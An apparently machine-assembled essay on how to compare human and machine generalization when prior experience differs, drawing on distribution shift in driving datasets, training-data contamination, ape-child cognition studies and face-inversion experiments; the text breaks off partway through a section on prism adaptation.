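# Defining out-of-distribution for people: how to compare human and machine generalization when prior experience differs

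## What out-of-distribution means for a model, and why people have no known training set

In machine learning, developers fit a program, called a model, to a large collection of examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A model that does well on inputs resembling those examples may do badly on unfamiliar ones, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers often judge models against people. An experimenter shows the same altered pictures or reworded problems to a model and to volunteers, finds that the volunteers' performance drops less, and concludes that people generalize better. That conclusion depends on what the model and the volunteers had encountered before the test. The model's training examples are stored and someone could search them, but nobody has a comparable record of what the volunteers have experienced over their lives.

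### Training, testing and the single distribution

Suppose a classifier names the objects in road photographs, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. Its developers gather photographs taken by day, pay people to label the objects correctly, and adjust the model until its answers mostly match the labels. Those labelled photographs are the training set. The developers hold back another batch, the test set, and score the model on it after training. Lohn (2020) notes in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that developers almost always draw the test set at random from the same pool as the training examples. A good score then means that the model copes with more daytime photographs from that pool, but doesn't show how it would handle photographs taken at night.

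A distribution describes how often each kind of input, paired with its correct answer, occurs in a body of data. Machine learning usually assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution (IID, for "independent and identically distributed"). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) notes that developers often extend this assumption to whatever the system encounters in use. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the main mathematical theories of generalization deal with the IID case, and that no guarantee holds in general once the assumption fails.

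If x is a photograph and y is its correct label, P_train(x, y) is the probability of meeting that pair in the training data, and P_test(x, y) is the probability of meeting it in the test. The test is out-of-distribution when P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y), a definition also given in the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). Strictly, this definition applies to whole datasets. People who call a single photograph out-of-distribution mean that it would be very improbable under P_train. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) accordingly count an input as out-of-distribution when its probability falls below a chosen threshold.

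### What can change between training and test

The joint probability is P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) is how often each input occurs and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is for a given input, and either factor can change.

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the relationship between inputs and labels, P(y | x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues illustrate it with a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The night images differ in brightness and contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

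In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Suppose the labels record whether the driver may turn right, and the city then bans right turns at red lights. The photographs look the same, but some of the correct labels have changed. A driver who hadn't heard of the ban would get those wrong too, so such a test reveals little about either learner unless both were told about the ban. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, also lists label shift, where the proportions of the labels change (more trucks, for example) but the trucks themselves look the same.

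Other inputs lie outside the training distribution's support, which is the region where it puts any probability. A Chinese road sign, an example from Hodge and colleagues, is outside the support for a system built for Europe. A European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside the support but thinly covered. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows why inputs outside the support need separate treatment. Where P_train(x) is zero, the training distribution does not determine P_train(y | x), so any answer there would be consistent with every training example. The question of whether the rule has changed for such an input therefore has no definite answer, however much training data there is.

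This bears on the night example. If the training set has no dark photographs, nothing in it establishes that a dim upright shape should be labelled "pedestrian". The developers rely on their own knowledge that it should when they call night a covariate shift. Chen and Xia address this by pairing test inputs with training inputs, mostly close neighbours, and comparing the answers across the pairs. That requires a measure of distance between inputs, which can be computed from raw pixels or from some processed description of the picture. Day and night photographs are far apart in pixels but might be close in a description that kept only the outlines of objects.

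### How much the night costs

*BDD100K* (2018), which introduced a large collection of driving videos recorded mostly in the United States, includes an experiment close to the running example. The researchers trained the same object detector (a model that locates and names objects in a picture) on three sets of 30,000 images and tested each version on daytime and non-daytime images. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100.

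| Training images | Tested by day | Tested outside daytime |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime only | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Non-daytime only | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The day-trained detector scores 7 points lower on non-daytime images than on daytime ones. Only about 2 of those points come from the lack of non-daytime images in its training, since a detector trained only on such images still reaches just 25.3 on them, and one trained on both kinds reaches 26.0. The other 5 or so seem to come from the dark itself, which makes objects hard to find for any version of the detector. Even the detector trained only on non-daytime images did slightly better on daytime images, which it had not trained on, than on non-daytime ones.

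Xu used the same collection with a different detector and tested only on night images, varying just the training images. The detector scored 31.8 when trained on 40,000 daytime images and 41.9 when 5,000 of those were swapped for night images. An even split gave 45.5, nearly 14 points more than daytime images alone. Xu's scores aren't directly comparable with the other study's because Xu counted looser matches as correct, and they come from a single random seed. Still, both studies found an effect in the same direction, but its size differed a lot, which is a reason to describe the effect of a shift only for a particular model and scoring rule.

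An experimenter might give the same night photographs to the day-trained detector and to a person who has driven for twenty years. Night is harder for the driver too, but the driver has spent a good part of those years driving in it. If the driver's score falls less than the detector's, the experimenter has compared a learner with night experience to one without any. A detector trained on both day and night photographs would have been a closer match for the driver.

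### Brittleness

From here on, brittleness means a large loss of performance when inputs or rules change but the task remains solvable. Failing to recognize an object in a photograph taken with the lens cap on doesn't count as brittleness, because no model or person could do it.

The term "brittleness" comes from the study of materials. Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh's *Brittle System Analysis* defines a system's hardness as its level of performance within tolerance, its ductility as its level of performance outside tolerance, and its brittleness as the ratio of hardness to ductility. A brittle system's performance declines suddenly and steeply, while a ductile system's declines gracefully. By this ratio, the brittleness of the day-trained detector in the table is about 1.3 and that of the mixed one is about 1.13, though both figures include the inherent difficulty of detection in the dark. *Toward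 a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) emphasizes that brittle systems fail just beyond the boundary of their expertise, and traces the complaint back to the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s.

Lohn doubts that neural networks fail abruptly once inputs leave the range of their training data. In Lohn's tests, performance fell gradually as inputs moved further from that data, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's. The networks also weren't especially dependable within that range by the standards engineers apply to aircraft or brakes. The loss in performance at one distance from the training data is therefore a poor guide to the loss at another, and one measurement inside the range and one outside it aren't enough to show whether the decline is abrupt or gradual.

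A model can also remain accurate on out-of-distribution inputs. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a small network trained to read handwritten digits rotated through a limited range of angles. Its accuracy stayed nearly the same at every test angle from −5 to 85 degrees, including some outside the training range.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) defines brittleness as unpredictable errors in situations that differ from the training data. It attributes these errors to shortcut learning, in which a model picks up associations that yield right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a detector that found cars by the shadows under them would work in daylight but fail after dark. This account is sensible for models, but it can't be applied to people as it stands, because people have no known training set to compare a new situation with.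 A definition based on a change to the task can at least apply to both.

### What a lifetime lacks

The most obvious difference from a model is that nobody has a full record of a person's experience. The driver could not list the roads, weather and near misses of twenty years, let alone count them. The closest anyone has come is with small children. *Baby Scale* (2026) trains language models on transcripts from BabyView, a set of videos from children between 6 and 36 months old. Even these records are incomplete, and the training sets in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) are smaller than the children's estimated total exposure. In that paper, models trained on different children's language performed differently, and each had a large advantage on the surroundings its own data came from. Even with a full recording of one driver's life, we would therefore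 know little about another driver's training set.

People also keep learning throughout their lives. Developers freeze a model before testing it, but the driver learns during the test, so by the fortieth dark photograph, the first thirty-nine are already part of the driver's experience. P_train for a person therefore changes while the experimenter is measuring against it. This also happens to some extent with commercial models, which Ilievski and colleagues note are updated often, partly from conversations with users.

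People also choose some of their own experience. A driver who sees poorly in the dark will take the train in winter, and one who enjoys empty roads will set out at midnight. How much night driving each has done therefore depends on how well each copes with it. An experimenter who finds that experienced night drivers do better cannot easily tell whether practice made them good or whether they drove at night because they were already good at it.

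The driver also experienced night as a moving scene, with engine noise, the pull of the steering wheel and the result of braking a moment too late, rather than as a set of labelled photographs. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the same difference for language: children learn mainly from speech with other people, tied to what they see, touch and do, while most language models learn from fixed bodies of text. There is some evidence that how people receive the data matters as well as what it contains. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024), researchers trained two small language models on real and synthetic child language and found no unique benefit from the order in which children hear it. They suggest that something other than the data, perhaps how children interact with it, explains how quickly children learn. If so, even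 a perfect transcript of a person's experience would leave out part of what it taught them.

Evolution also shaped people before they had any experience. Ilievski and colleagues attribute people's ability to learn from few examples largely to strong prior expectations about physical objects and other people's behaviour, which they trace to "evolution, experience, or both". Whatever a learner has before any experience of its own is called an innate prior. For example, a newborn's eyes already have cells for dim light. A model also has innate priors, in the design its developers gave it, but that design is written down.

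### Models whose boundary is also unclear

The daytime classifier reflects an older practice in which a team assembled a training set for one purpose and knew roughly what was in it. Most prominent models now begin with pretraining, a very large stage of training, usually on text or images from the web. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Wang and colleagues argue that a single P_train is too coarse for such a system. Each stage has its own distribution, and an input can be ordinary in one and unusual in another. For example, a coding request in an odd format may resemble plenty of pretraining text but nothing in the instruction data. Wang and colleagues call a training distribution observable when a representative sample is available, partially observable when there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative part, and unobservable when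 there is no sample. Pretraining data is often partially observable or unobservable, as is the driver's past experience.

A test can look new to a model trained on web-scale data even when the training data included similar examples. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, was known for recognizing objects in drawings and paintings, which earlier models trained on photographs did badly. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted the kind of web collection used to train CLIP and found that at least 7.9% of it, some 16 million pictures, consisted of drawings, paintings and similar images. They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images alone. It scored 17.8% on cleaned tests of drawings and paintings, against 39.6% for a version trained on an equally large random sample of the web collection. Much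 of the apparent generalization had come from familiarity with the style. In the road example, a web-trained model's data very probably included night streets, so a night test would be no newer to the model than to the driver.

Outsiders can seldom check what a model was trained on. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) compared the documentation of 41 model releases with 24 criteria for disclosing pretraining, and the average release met 8.9. Three releases described the kinds of sources in their data in enough detail to meet that criterion, and none met the criterion for overlap between training data and tests. Disclosure is not clearly improving either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and that training data was among the most opaque areas.

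Even public training data does not settle whether a test is out of distribution for a model. The developers of the language model Olmo 3 publish its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 1% of its pretraining data and all of its later training data for items that matched test problems in substance, whatever the wording. They found at least one match for about 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming test, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. Olmo 3's developers had tried to keep test items out of the training data, but at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test they reported on appeared there word for word, an error they have since corrected.

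Researchers who need to be certain that an input is new to a language model may have to train the model themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained one from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, and then tested it on stories with typos added. The typos were almost certainly out-of-distribution for that model. But a model trained only on short stories is much narrower than the models that people want to compare with themselves.

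## Stating which question the comparison is meant to answer

Whether unequal experience spoils a comparison depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. A transport company choosing between a driver with twenty years' experience and a detector trained only on daytime images to watch a road tonight doesn't need to know how each acquired its skill. A researcher who wants to know whether brains make better use of examples than neural networks has to account for the difference in experience, because the driver has had night examples and the detector has had none. A vision scientist might only want to know whether the detector picks out a pedestrian the way the driver does, in which case their scores may hardly matter.

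"Are people less brittle than models?" can mean any of three questions, which we call the deployment, learning and mechanism questions. The deployment question is which of the two copes better given the experience it already has. The learning question is which generalizes better from equal experience. The mechanism question is whether the two reach their answers by similar processes. An experimenter can easily gather evidence on the deployment question and then draw a conclusion about learning, and the table below is meant to help them notice when they do.

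| Question | What must match | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The inputs and the scoring, under the conditions each would really work in | Past experience, innate priors, and any time or tools that each would really have |
| Learning | Relevant prior experience and test conditions | Innate priors, if they count as part of the learner |
| Mechanism | The individual test items and the answer options; also experience, if a difference in behaviour is to count as a difference in processing | Overall accuracy |

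### What a score depends on

Let S(s, e, c, t) be the score of system s, with prior experience e, under test conditions c, on task t. The system is the learner and its innate priors, meaning a human brain at birth or a network's design before training. The conditions are the instructions, the time limit and everything else about how the experimenter runs the test. The task is a set of inputs with their correct answers, such as night photographs and the objects in them.

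Brittleness concerns a loss, so the quantity of interest is

loss = S(s, e, c, day) − S(s, e, c, night).

Subtracting the night score from the day score removes any effect that is the same in both conditions. If awkward answer buttons lower the driver's score by five points both by day and by night, the difference stays the same. But years of night driving raise the night score much more than the day score, so they change the difference. An experimenter who reports the drop in score instead of the raw scores therefore still has to ask what each learner had seen before.

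Suppose, leaving out the day scores for simplicity, that the driver scores 90 on the night photographs and the detector scores 60. The 30-point gap could come from the difference between the two systems, the difference in their night experience, or both. To separate these effects, the experimenter would also need scores for a person with no night experience and a detector with a lot of it, which can't be worked out from the two observed scores.

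| Learner and night experience | If only experience matters | If only the system matters | If both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, much (observed) | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Detector, none (observed) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Person, none (missing) | 60 | 90 | 80 |
| Detector, much (missing) | 90 | 60 | 95 |

If only experience matters, the two learners tie whenever their experience is equal. If only the system matters, the person is 30 points better at either level of experience. In the last column, the person leads by 20 points when neither has night experience, but the detector leads by 5 when both have plenty. The learning question then has no single answer, so an experimenter has to state the level of experience at which the comparison holds.

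There is also no single correct way to divide the 30-point gap in that column. Giving the detector night experience raises its score by 35 points, which turns the person's 30-point lead into a 5-point deficit. Taking night experience away from the person instead lowers the person's score by 10 points, which reduces the lead to 20. Experience therefore accounts for either 35 points, which is more than the whole gap, or 10 points, depending on whose experience changes.

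The raw gap sometimes supports a weaker conclusion. If extra night experience never lowers a night score, the detector would score at least 60 with much of it, and the person would score at most 90 with none. The raw gap of 30 is therefore an upper bound on the person's lead at equal experience, whichever level the experimenter picks. The same reasoning gives a lower bound when the less experienced learner scores higher. If someone who had never been out after dark beat a detector trained on a million night photographs, that person's lead at equal experience would be at least as large as the observed one, and the experimenter could say who learns better without matching their experience. But both arguments require one learner's experience to contain everything relevant in the other's. A web-trained model has processed more text about roads than any driver could read but has never felt a car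 skid, so neither learner's experience contains the other's.

### When no level of experience is available to both

Researchers can often obtain the model's missing score, as Xu did by adding night images to the detector's training set. The missing human score is harder to obtain, because it would require adults who have never seen the dark. With a modern language model, both scores may be impossible to obtain, since no person can read trillions of words and no model has experienced a human childhood.

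If no value of e is available to both learners, we can't observe S(person, e, c, t) and S(model, e, c, t) at the same e, so the learning question has no direct answer. Testing more volunteers would only make the two observed scores more precise. Chen and Xia make the same kind of point about inputs outside the training support, where many incompatible answers fit equally well because there are no data.

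An experimenter can still get an indirect answer by adding an assumption. One option is to extrapolate each learner's curve beyond the experience it has had. Another is to reduce experience to a single number, such as how many images each learner has seen, and match learners on that number. How much this match can show depends on how the experimenter counts. An hour of night driving is 60 images at one glance a minute and 108,000 at thirty frames a second, so the same learner may look data-efficient by one count and inefficient by the other.

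### Efficiency as the thing to measure

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is an influential attempt to make the learning question precise. It defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and the difficulty of the generalization. Chollet doesn't measure skill alone because a developer with unlimited data, or unlimited freedom to build in the answers, can get high scores on any number of tasks from a system that barely generalizes. By this definition, if two systems have similar priors and similar experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. Chollet also wants tests of general AI to assume roughly the knowledge priors that people have, which is the idea behind the ARC puzzles.

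*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the definition as a ratio of the speed of acquiring a skill to the experience, knowledge and structural priors needed to acquire it. An experimenter who can divide by experience need not equalize it, so the ratio seems to offer a way around the missing scores, but it doesn't work with every score as the numerator. If the detector has had 100 units of experience in all and the driver 200, then in the column of the invented table where only experience matters, the detector's ratio is 60/100 = 0.60 and the driver's is 90/200 = 0.45. The detector looks a third more efficient, though by assumption the two would tie with equal experience. This happens because early gains usually take less experience than later ones, so the ratio favors the learner with less experience.

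Comparing how much experience each learner needs to reach the same level of skill avoids that error. But this requires a record of how each learner's skill grew, which nobody has for an adult, and a common unit for measuring both years of driving and thousands of photographs. Chollet's formal version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce it. This gives a unit in principle, but no general procedure can compute that length.

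Whether to divide a learner's score by its innate priors is a separate decision. Doing so removes evolution's contribution from a person's score. Someone studying how well a brain uses new evidence may want that, but someone asking whether brains are better learners than networks may regard evolution's contribution as the whole point. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, raises a broader doubt about whether the ordinary notion of intelligence comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills, although it accepts such efficiency as one sign of intelligence. A comparison of generalization can report the efficiency without settling that question.

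### Experience as part of the system

People who use models can reasonably object to matching prior experience, because that experience is part of what they are getting. Someone who hires a driver benefits from what the driver has learned since childhood, just as someone who licenses a web-trained model benefits from its pretraining. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP owed much of its skill with drawings to the drawings in its training data, but someone with a folder of drawings to sort should care about the skill, however the model acquired it.

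Biology supports a stronger form of the objection. In *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?*, the primatologist Christophe Boesch (2007) defends what he calls a developmentalist approach, on which an individual's abilities come from a constant interaction between its genes and the conditions it grows up in. On that view, no chimpanzee or child has abilities that are independent of upbringing. Likewise, in the last column of the invented table, which learner is better depends on the level of experience. Boesch's view seems right, but it is a reason to state the level of experience rather than leave it out.

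For the deployment question, unequal experience is not a flaw, but the user still needs to know what that experience was. CLIP's score on drawings indicates how it will do on drawings like those on the web, but much less about how it will do on a road sign that the city will introduce next year. Two models with identical scores could perform very differently on that sign if one of them got its score by training on the test items.

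### What a failed test shows

Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws on a distinction from cognitive science that shows why the test conditions, c, matter. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. A person and a machine may behave differently because their capacities differ, or because something peripheral kept one of them from showing a capacity it has.

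Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply this to language models. Anthropocentric bias is, roughly, holding a model to human standards without a good reason and refusing to consider that it might have a real ability that differs from ours. One form, which they call auxiliary oversight, is overlooking an incidental obstacle that lowers a model's score despite its competence. For instance, a cap on answer length might cut off a calculation that the model could have finished. Psychologists routinely allow for such obstacles in people, and wouldn't conclude that a volunteer who misreads the instructions on an arithmetic test can't add. Millière and Rathkopf warn equally against the opposite mistake, anthropomorphic bias, which is crediting a model with human qualities on thin evidence.

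The human side of the comparison can also be flawed. Cameron Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* observes that critics of deep learning examine the machine's performance sceptically but give little scrutiny to how they chose and scored its human equivalent. Buckner calls the resulting bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of what humans can do. A critic makes this mistake by faulting the detector for missing one pedestrian in four at night without finding out how many the driver misses. The critic can easily avoid it by showing people the same photographs and counting the pedestrians they miss.

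The distinction between performance and competence is harder to apply in practice, because a defender can excuse any failure as one of performance. If the defender names the obstacle that supposedly caused the failure, the experimenter can test the excuse by removing that obstacle, keeping everything else the same, and comparing S(s, e, c₁, t) with S(s, e, c₂, t). If the score does not rise, the excuse fails. If it does rise, people with different purposes will still interpret the result differently. Suppose a model solves a problem in one wording and fails it in another. A researcher studying competence will see the second wording as an obstacle to remove, but a company whose customers will use every possible wording will see the failure as brittleness, and removing that wording from the test would hide the brittleness the company needs to measure.

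### Similar scores and similar mechanisms

Millière and Rathkopf's other form of anthropocentric bias, mechanistic chauvinism, bears on the mechanism question. It means dismissing a model's way of solving a problem as not genuinely competent because it differs from the human way. A detector that finds cars by the shadows under them is flawed because it fails when there are no shadows, and an experimenter can establish this without knowing how people find cars. If a method equally unlike the human one kept working after dark, the difference would not be a flaw.

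The converse error is to infer a similar mechanism from a similar score. The blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (Error Statistics, 2026) recounts a 2023 argument by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. Because deep networks recognize objects about as well as people or better, many researchers have supposed that the networks learn to do it in a similar way. Bowers and colleagues consider the evidence for this remarkably weak and call for severe tests, which a claim would very probably fail if it were false. Matching accuracy is not a severe test of similar processing, since many different processes would produce it.

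Comparing which items each learner gets wrong is more informative. Suppose the driver and a detector are each right on 80% of the photographs. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would therefore agree on 68% by chance, so that level of agreement would not be evidence of a shared method. If they agreed on 90%, a standard correction for chance would give (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even that could arise because some photographs are hard for almost any method. If they made errors on different photographs, the cause might be different processing or different training, so experience needs to be matched here as well.

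Comparing the two systems' internal activity doesn't yet settle whether they are alike. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes a literature with many competing measures of similarity between neural systems but no agreed account of what it means for two of them to be alike.

### Apes and children

Psychologists who compare apes with children have long argued over the same difficulties. Boesch reviewed 23 publications from the previous ten years that compared the two on cognitive tasks. All of them compared captive apes with children who lived with their families. In most, the ape faced a human experimenter through a barrier, while the child shared a room with the experimenter, often with a parent there too. Thirteen of the 16 studies that put a barrier in front of only the apes concluded that humans were superior, compared with one of the 7 studies without a barrier. All 10 studies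 that combined the barrier with a parent's presence favoured humans, while none of the 5 that avoided both did.

These counts are striking, but they don't establish that the barrier or the parent made the difference. The studies also differed in their tasks, which confounds Boesch's own comparison: a task that depends on human gestures may be both more likely to involve a barrier and harder for an ape. Boesch did suggest that a parent could matter by giving a child unconscious cues, and complained that nobody had run the control trials that would measure the effect.

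Tomasello and Call (2008), in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, replied that experimenters already control for most such threats. They added that there was no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence, especially from human-raised apes, that they have more. Tomasello (2018), in *Great Apes and Human Development*, gives an example of the controls. In a false-belief test, the subject has to predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. Apes that failed such a test did well, with the same human experimenter and the same procedure, when they only had to tell whether someone knew a fact. The experimenter's unfamiliar species can't by itself explain why they failed one test and succeeded on the other.

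This is a good argument. As with subtracting night scores from day scores, a handicap that lowers both scores equally cancels out, but one that lowers scores more on the harder test does not. The argument also doesn't control for experience, since a child may have had years of conversation about what other people think. Tomasello has since revised the conclusion somewhat. In later experiments that recorded where apes looked, the apes anticipated where someone with a false belief would go, though in many studies they still don't act on other individuals' beliefs.

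Tomasello's own history contains an even clearer case of test conditions hiding an ability. The early experiments required an ape to cooperate with a human and gave mostly negative results. Then Brian Hare, Josep Call and Tomasello had chimpanzees compete for food with a dominant chimpanzee, and found that the subordinates could tell what their rival had and hadn't seen.

The two sides also disagreed about which children should represent humans. Boesch collected the ages at which most children in various societies pass the false-belief test: 4 among middle-class Westerners, 5 in city schools in Peru, India and Thailand, 7 among the Tolai of Papua New Guinea, and 9 among the Mofu of Cameroon. Tomasello cites a study of three very different cultures that found nearly identical ages for pointing, imitation and other basic social skills. These findings are compatible because the basic skills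 appear earlier in life than the understanding of false beliefs. A "human" score can therefore be fairly general for one task but specific to certain cultures for another.

In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) renewed the criticism, citing nine well-known studies that had reported a human advantage. None used the same procedure for both species, and the ages of the apes and the children overlapped in only one. One study compared one-year-old children with apes whose average age was 19. Since then, and in some cases before, researchers have matched several of these conditions separately, with varied results.

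Distance made a large difference. In one of the nine studies, about half the children pointed at a toy that was out of reach without first going closer, and none of the ten apes did the equivalent with food. But the toys were less than 2 metres from the children, and the food was 6 metres from the apes. When Leavens and other colleagues offered food to 166 chimpanzees at roughly the distance used with the children, about half signalled from where they were.

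Rearing also mattered. An earlier study had found that two-and-a-half-year-old children outperformed apes on social tasks but not on physical ones. Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011), in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, objected that it had not controlled for upbringing. They compared 20 chimpanzees and bonobos matched for age and sex, half raised by humans and half in standard nurseries. The human-raised apes were significantly better at following human cues such as pointing. This shows that experience affects how apes perform, but not that it closes the gap with children. Leavens and colleagues do report that the human-raised apes in another study performed about as well as the children, but that study had only two such apes. Berio and Moore (2023) think that research on apes raised in human environments has real shortcomings but deserves renewed attention if interpreted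 cautiously.

The barrier has turned out to matter less than Boesch's counts suggested. Clark and Leavens (2019), in *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, note that in published tests of following a human gesture to a hidden reward, 99% of the primates sat behind a barrier and fewer than 1% of the dogs did. Psychologists had nonetheless used such tests to argue that dogs evolved a skill that apes lack. Clark and Leavens therefore tested pet dogs from inside a child's playpen. In their first experiment, the playpen did not significantly change how often dogs chose the right cup, although dogs inside it more often made no choice. In the second, which used a different pointing gesture, only the dogs without a playpen did better than chance, but the two groups did not differ significantly.

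Other differences have remained after matching. Wobber (2014) compared children with young apes instead of adult apes, and the children still did better on social tasks. Apes raised in human homes, with much the same exposure to speech as a child, do not learn to speak. Leavens and colleagues accept this as a true species difference, though they are sceptical of nearly every other claim of this kind. This evidence is more convincing than the nine studies they criticize because the apes had the relevant experience.

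For some abilities, researchers may never be able to make the comparison that would separate the effects of species and upbringing. *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzee and human infants had broadly comparable social skills during the first year. From 10 months, however, the human infants became much more successful at joint attention, in which two individuals attend to the same thing together, while the chimpanzees did not. The chimpanzees had grown up in a laboratory and the children at home, so either species or institutional rearing could explain the difference. Moving older apes to better surroundings might not show which. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes adult chimpanzees that had spent their first two years in impoverished conditions. Even after six years in the same facility as mother-raised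 chimpanzees, they adapted less well than those peers when an experimenter reversed a rule they had learned. Raising infant apes in human families would come closest to providing the needed comparison, but many researchers now consider that unethical.

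## Deciding what counts as out-of-distribution for a person

An experimenter who wants to know how people cope with out-of-distribution inputs has to decide which inputs those are. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, argue that the term has no clear meaning for people, since they have no finite training set. An experimenter can still give it a meaning, and at least four are workable. An input counts as out-of-distribution for a person if:

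- nothing sufficiently similar occurred in the person's past (the history definition)
- it breaks a pattern that an experimenter taught the person in the laboratory (the laboratory definition)
- the person judges it unfamiliar (the familiarity definition)
- the person's performance drops on it (the performance definition)

The same input can be out-of-distribution under one of these definitions but not another. Psychologists have studied three cases closely enough to show where the definitions differ: upside-down faces, vision through prisms, and curves that people must extend beyond the range they learned.

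### Upside-down faces

Nearly every face a person sees is upright. Yin (1969), in *Looking at Upside-Down Faces*, tested whether turning pictures upside down harms memory for faces more than for other things that people usually see one way up. In the first experiment, 26 volunteers looked at 40 pictures for three seconds each. They then saw 24 pairs of one old and one new picture, and had to pick the old one from each pair. The pictures were the same way up in both stages. Each volunteer saw 12 test pairs of each material in each orientation, so guessing would produce about 6 errors in each set of 12.

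| Material | Mean errors upright | Mean errors upside down | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.89 | 4.35 | 3.46 |
| Houses | 2.23 | 3.42 | 1.19 |
| Stick figures in motion | 2.35 | 3.27 | 0.92 |
| Aeroplanes | 3.65 | 3.85 | 0.20 |

Inversion turned faces from the easiest material to remember into the hardest. Faces might have lost more only because they started out easiest, so Yin ran another experiment with drawings of faces and of faceless figures in period costume. Volunteers remembered the costumes better than the faces, but inversion still increased errors more for faces (from 1.35 to 2.69) than for costumes (from 0.48 to 0.78). Yin concluded that people are unused to upside-down things in general and that an additional factor affects only faces. Diamond and Carey (1986), in *Why Faces Are and Are Not Special*, showed that faces are not unique in this respect and attributed the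 effect to expertise. Children, who have had less practice with faces, also lose less from inversion than adults do.

If expertise is the cause, the size of the loss depends on how much practice people have had with upright faces as well as on how rarely they see inverted ones. Yin's volunteers can't have seen many upside-down aeroplanes, yet inversion didn't significantly affect their memory for aeroplanes, partly because they remembered them poorly either way up. Under the performance definition, upside-down faces are therefore out-of-distribution but upside-down aeroplanes aren't, although both are rare.

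The laboratory definition also gives an odd result here. Volunteers who studied upside-down faces and were tested the same way made 4.35 errors. In a separate experiment, 21 other volunteers studied the faces upright and saw them upside down only in the test, so the test differed from what they had studied, yet they made fewer errors, 3.81. The gap is small and the groups were different people, but there is no sign that changing the orientation between study and test did any harm beyond that of inversion itself. The volunteers' lifelong practice with upright faces probably mattered more than anything they learned in the laboratory.

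How strange a picture looks can be a bad guide to how new it is, although familiarity seems more promising at first. Participants in *Revisiting the Perception of Upside-Down Faces* rated faces from 1 (normal) to 7 (bizarre), and their ratings of unaltered faces rose steadily as the faces turned from upright to upside down. But Araragi, Aotani and Kitaoka (2012) describe the Thatcher illusion, in which a photographed face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque when upright and much less so when the whole picture is inverted. The inverted version is hardly closer to anything people normally see. Yin's task was also a familiarity judgement of a kind, since volunteers had to say which picture they had seen a little earlier, and they were wrong 36% of the time with upside-down faces.

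### Similar in which description?

The history definition depends on what "sufficiently similar" means. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be everything a person has encountered, and let φ(x) be some description of an input x. The input is out-of-distribution if

min d(φ(x), φ(xᵢ)) > τ,

where d is a distance between descriptions, the minimum is over all the past inputs, and τ is a cutoff. The experimenter has to choose φ, d and τ, and the choice of φ can reverse the answer.

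Suppose a crude picture of a face records the brightness of four patches, from forehead to chin, as (0, 0, 1, 1). Upside down, the same face is (1, 1, 0, 0). A stranger's upright face is (0, 0, 1, 0.8). In raw brightness, the inverted face is 2 away from the original and the stranger's is 0.2 away, so the inverted face is ten times as far. If φ instead lists the patches starting from the darker end, the inverted face is identical to the original, and the stranger's is farther away.

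Which description people use is an empirical question. Yin's volunteers said they tried to form a general impression of an upright face, but none reported managing this with an inverted one, which suggests that the description they used depends on orientation. However, an experimenter who chooses φ to fit the test scores has turned the history definition into the performance definition. It would be safer to get φ from separate evidence, such as other volunteers' ratings of how alike two pictures look.

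### Seeing through prisms

In *The effects of prior exposure to prism lenses* (2023), participants pointed at a target while wearing either plain lenses or prisms of varying strength that shifted their view to the right. People wearing plain lenses missed sideways by about 6 mm on average. Those with prisms missed by far more at first, but their errors returned to the baseline level within 60 trials.

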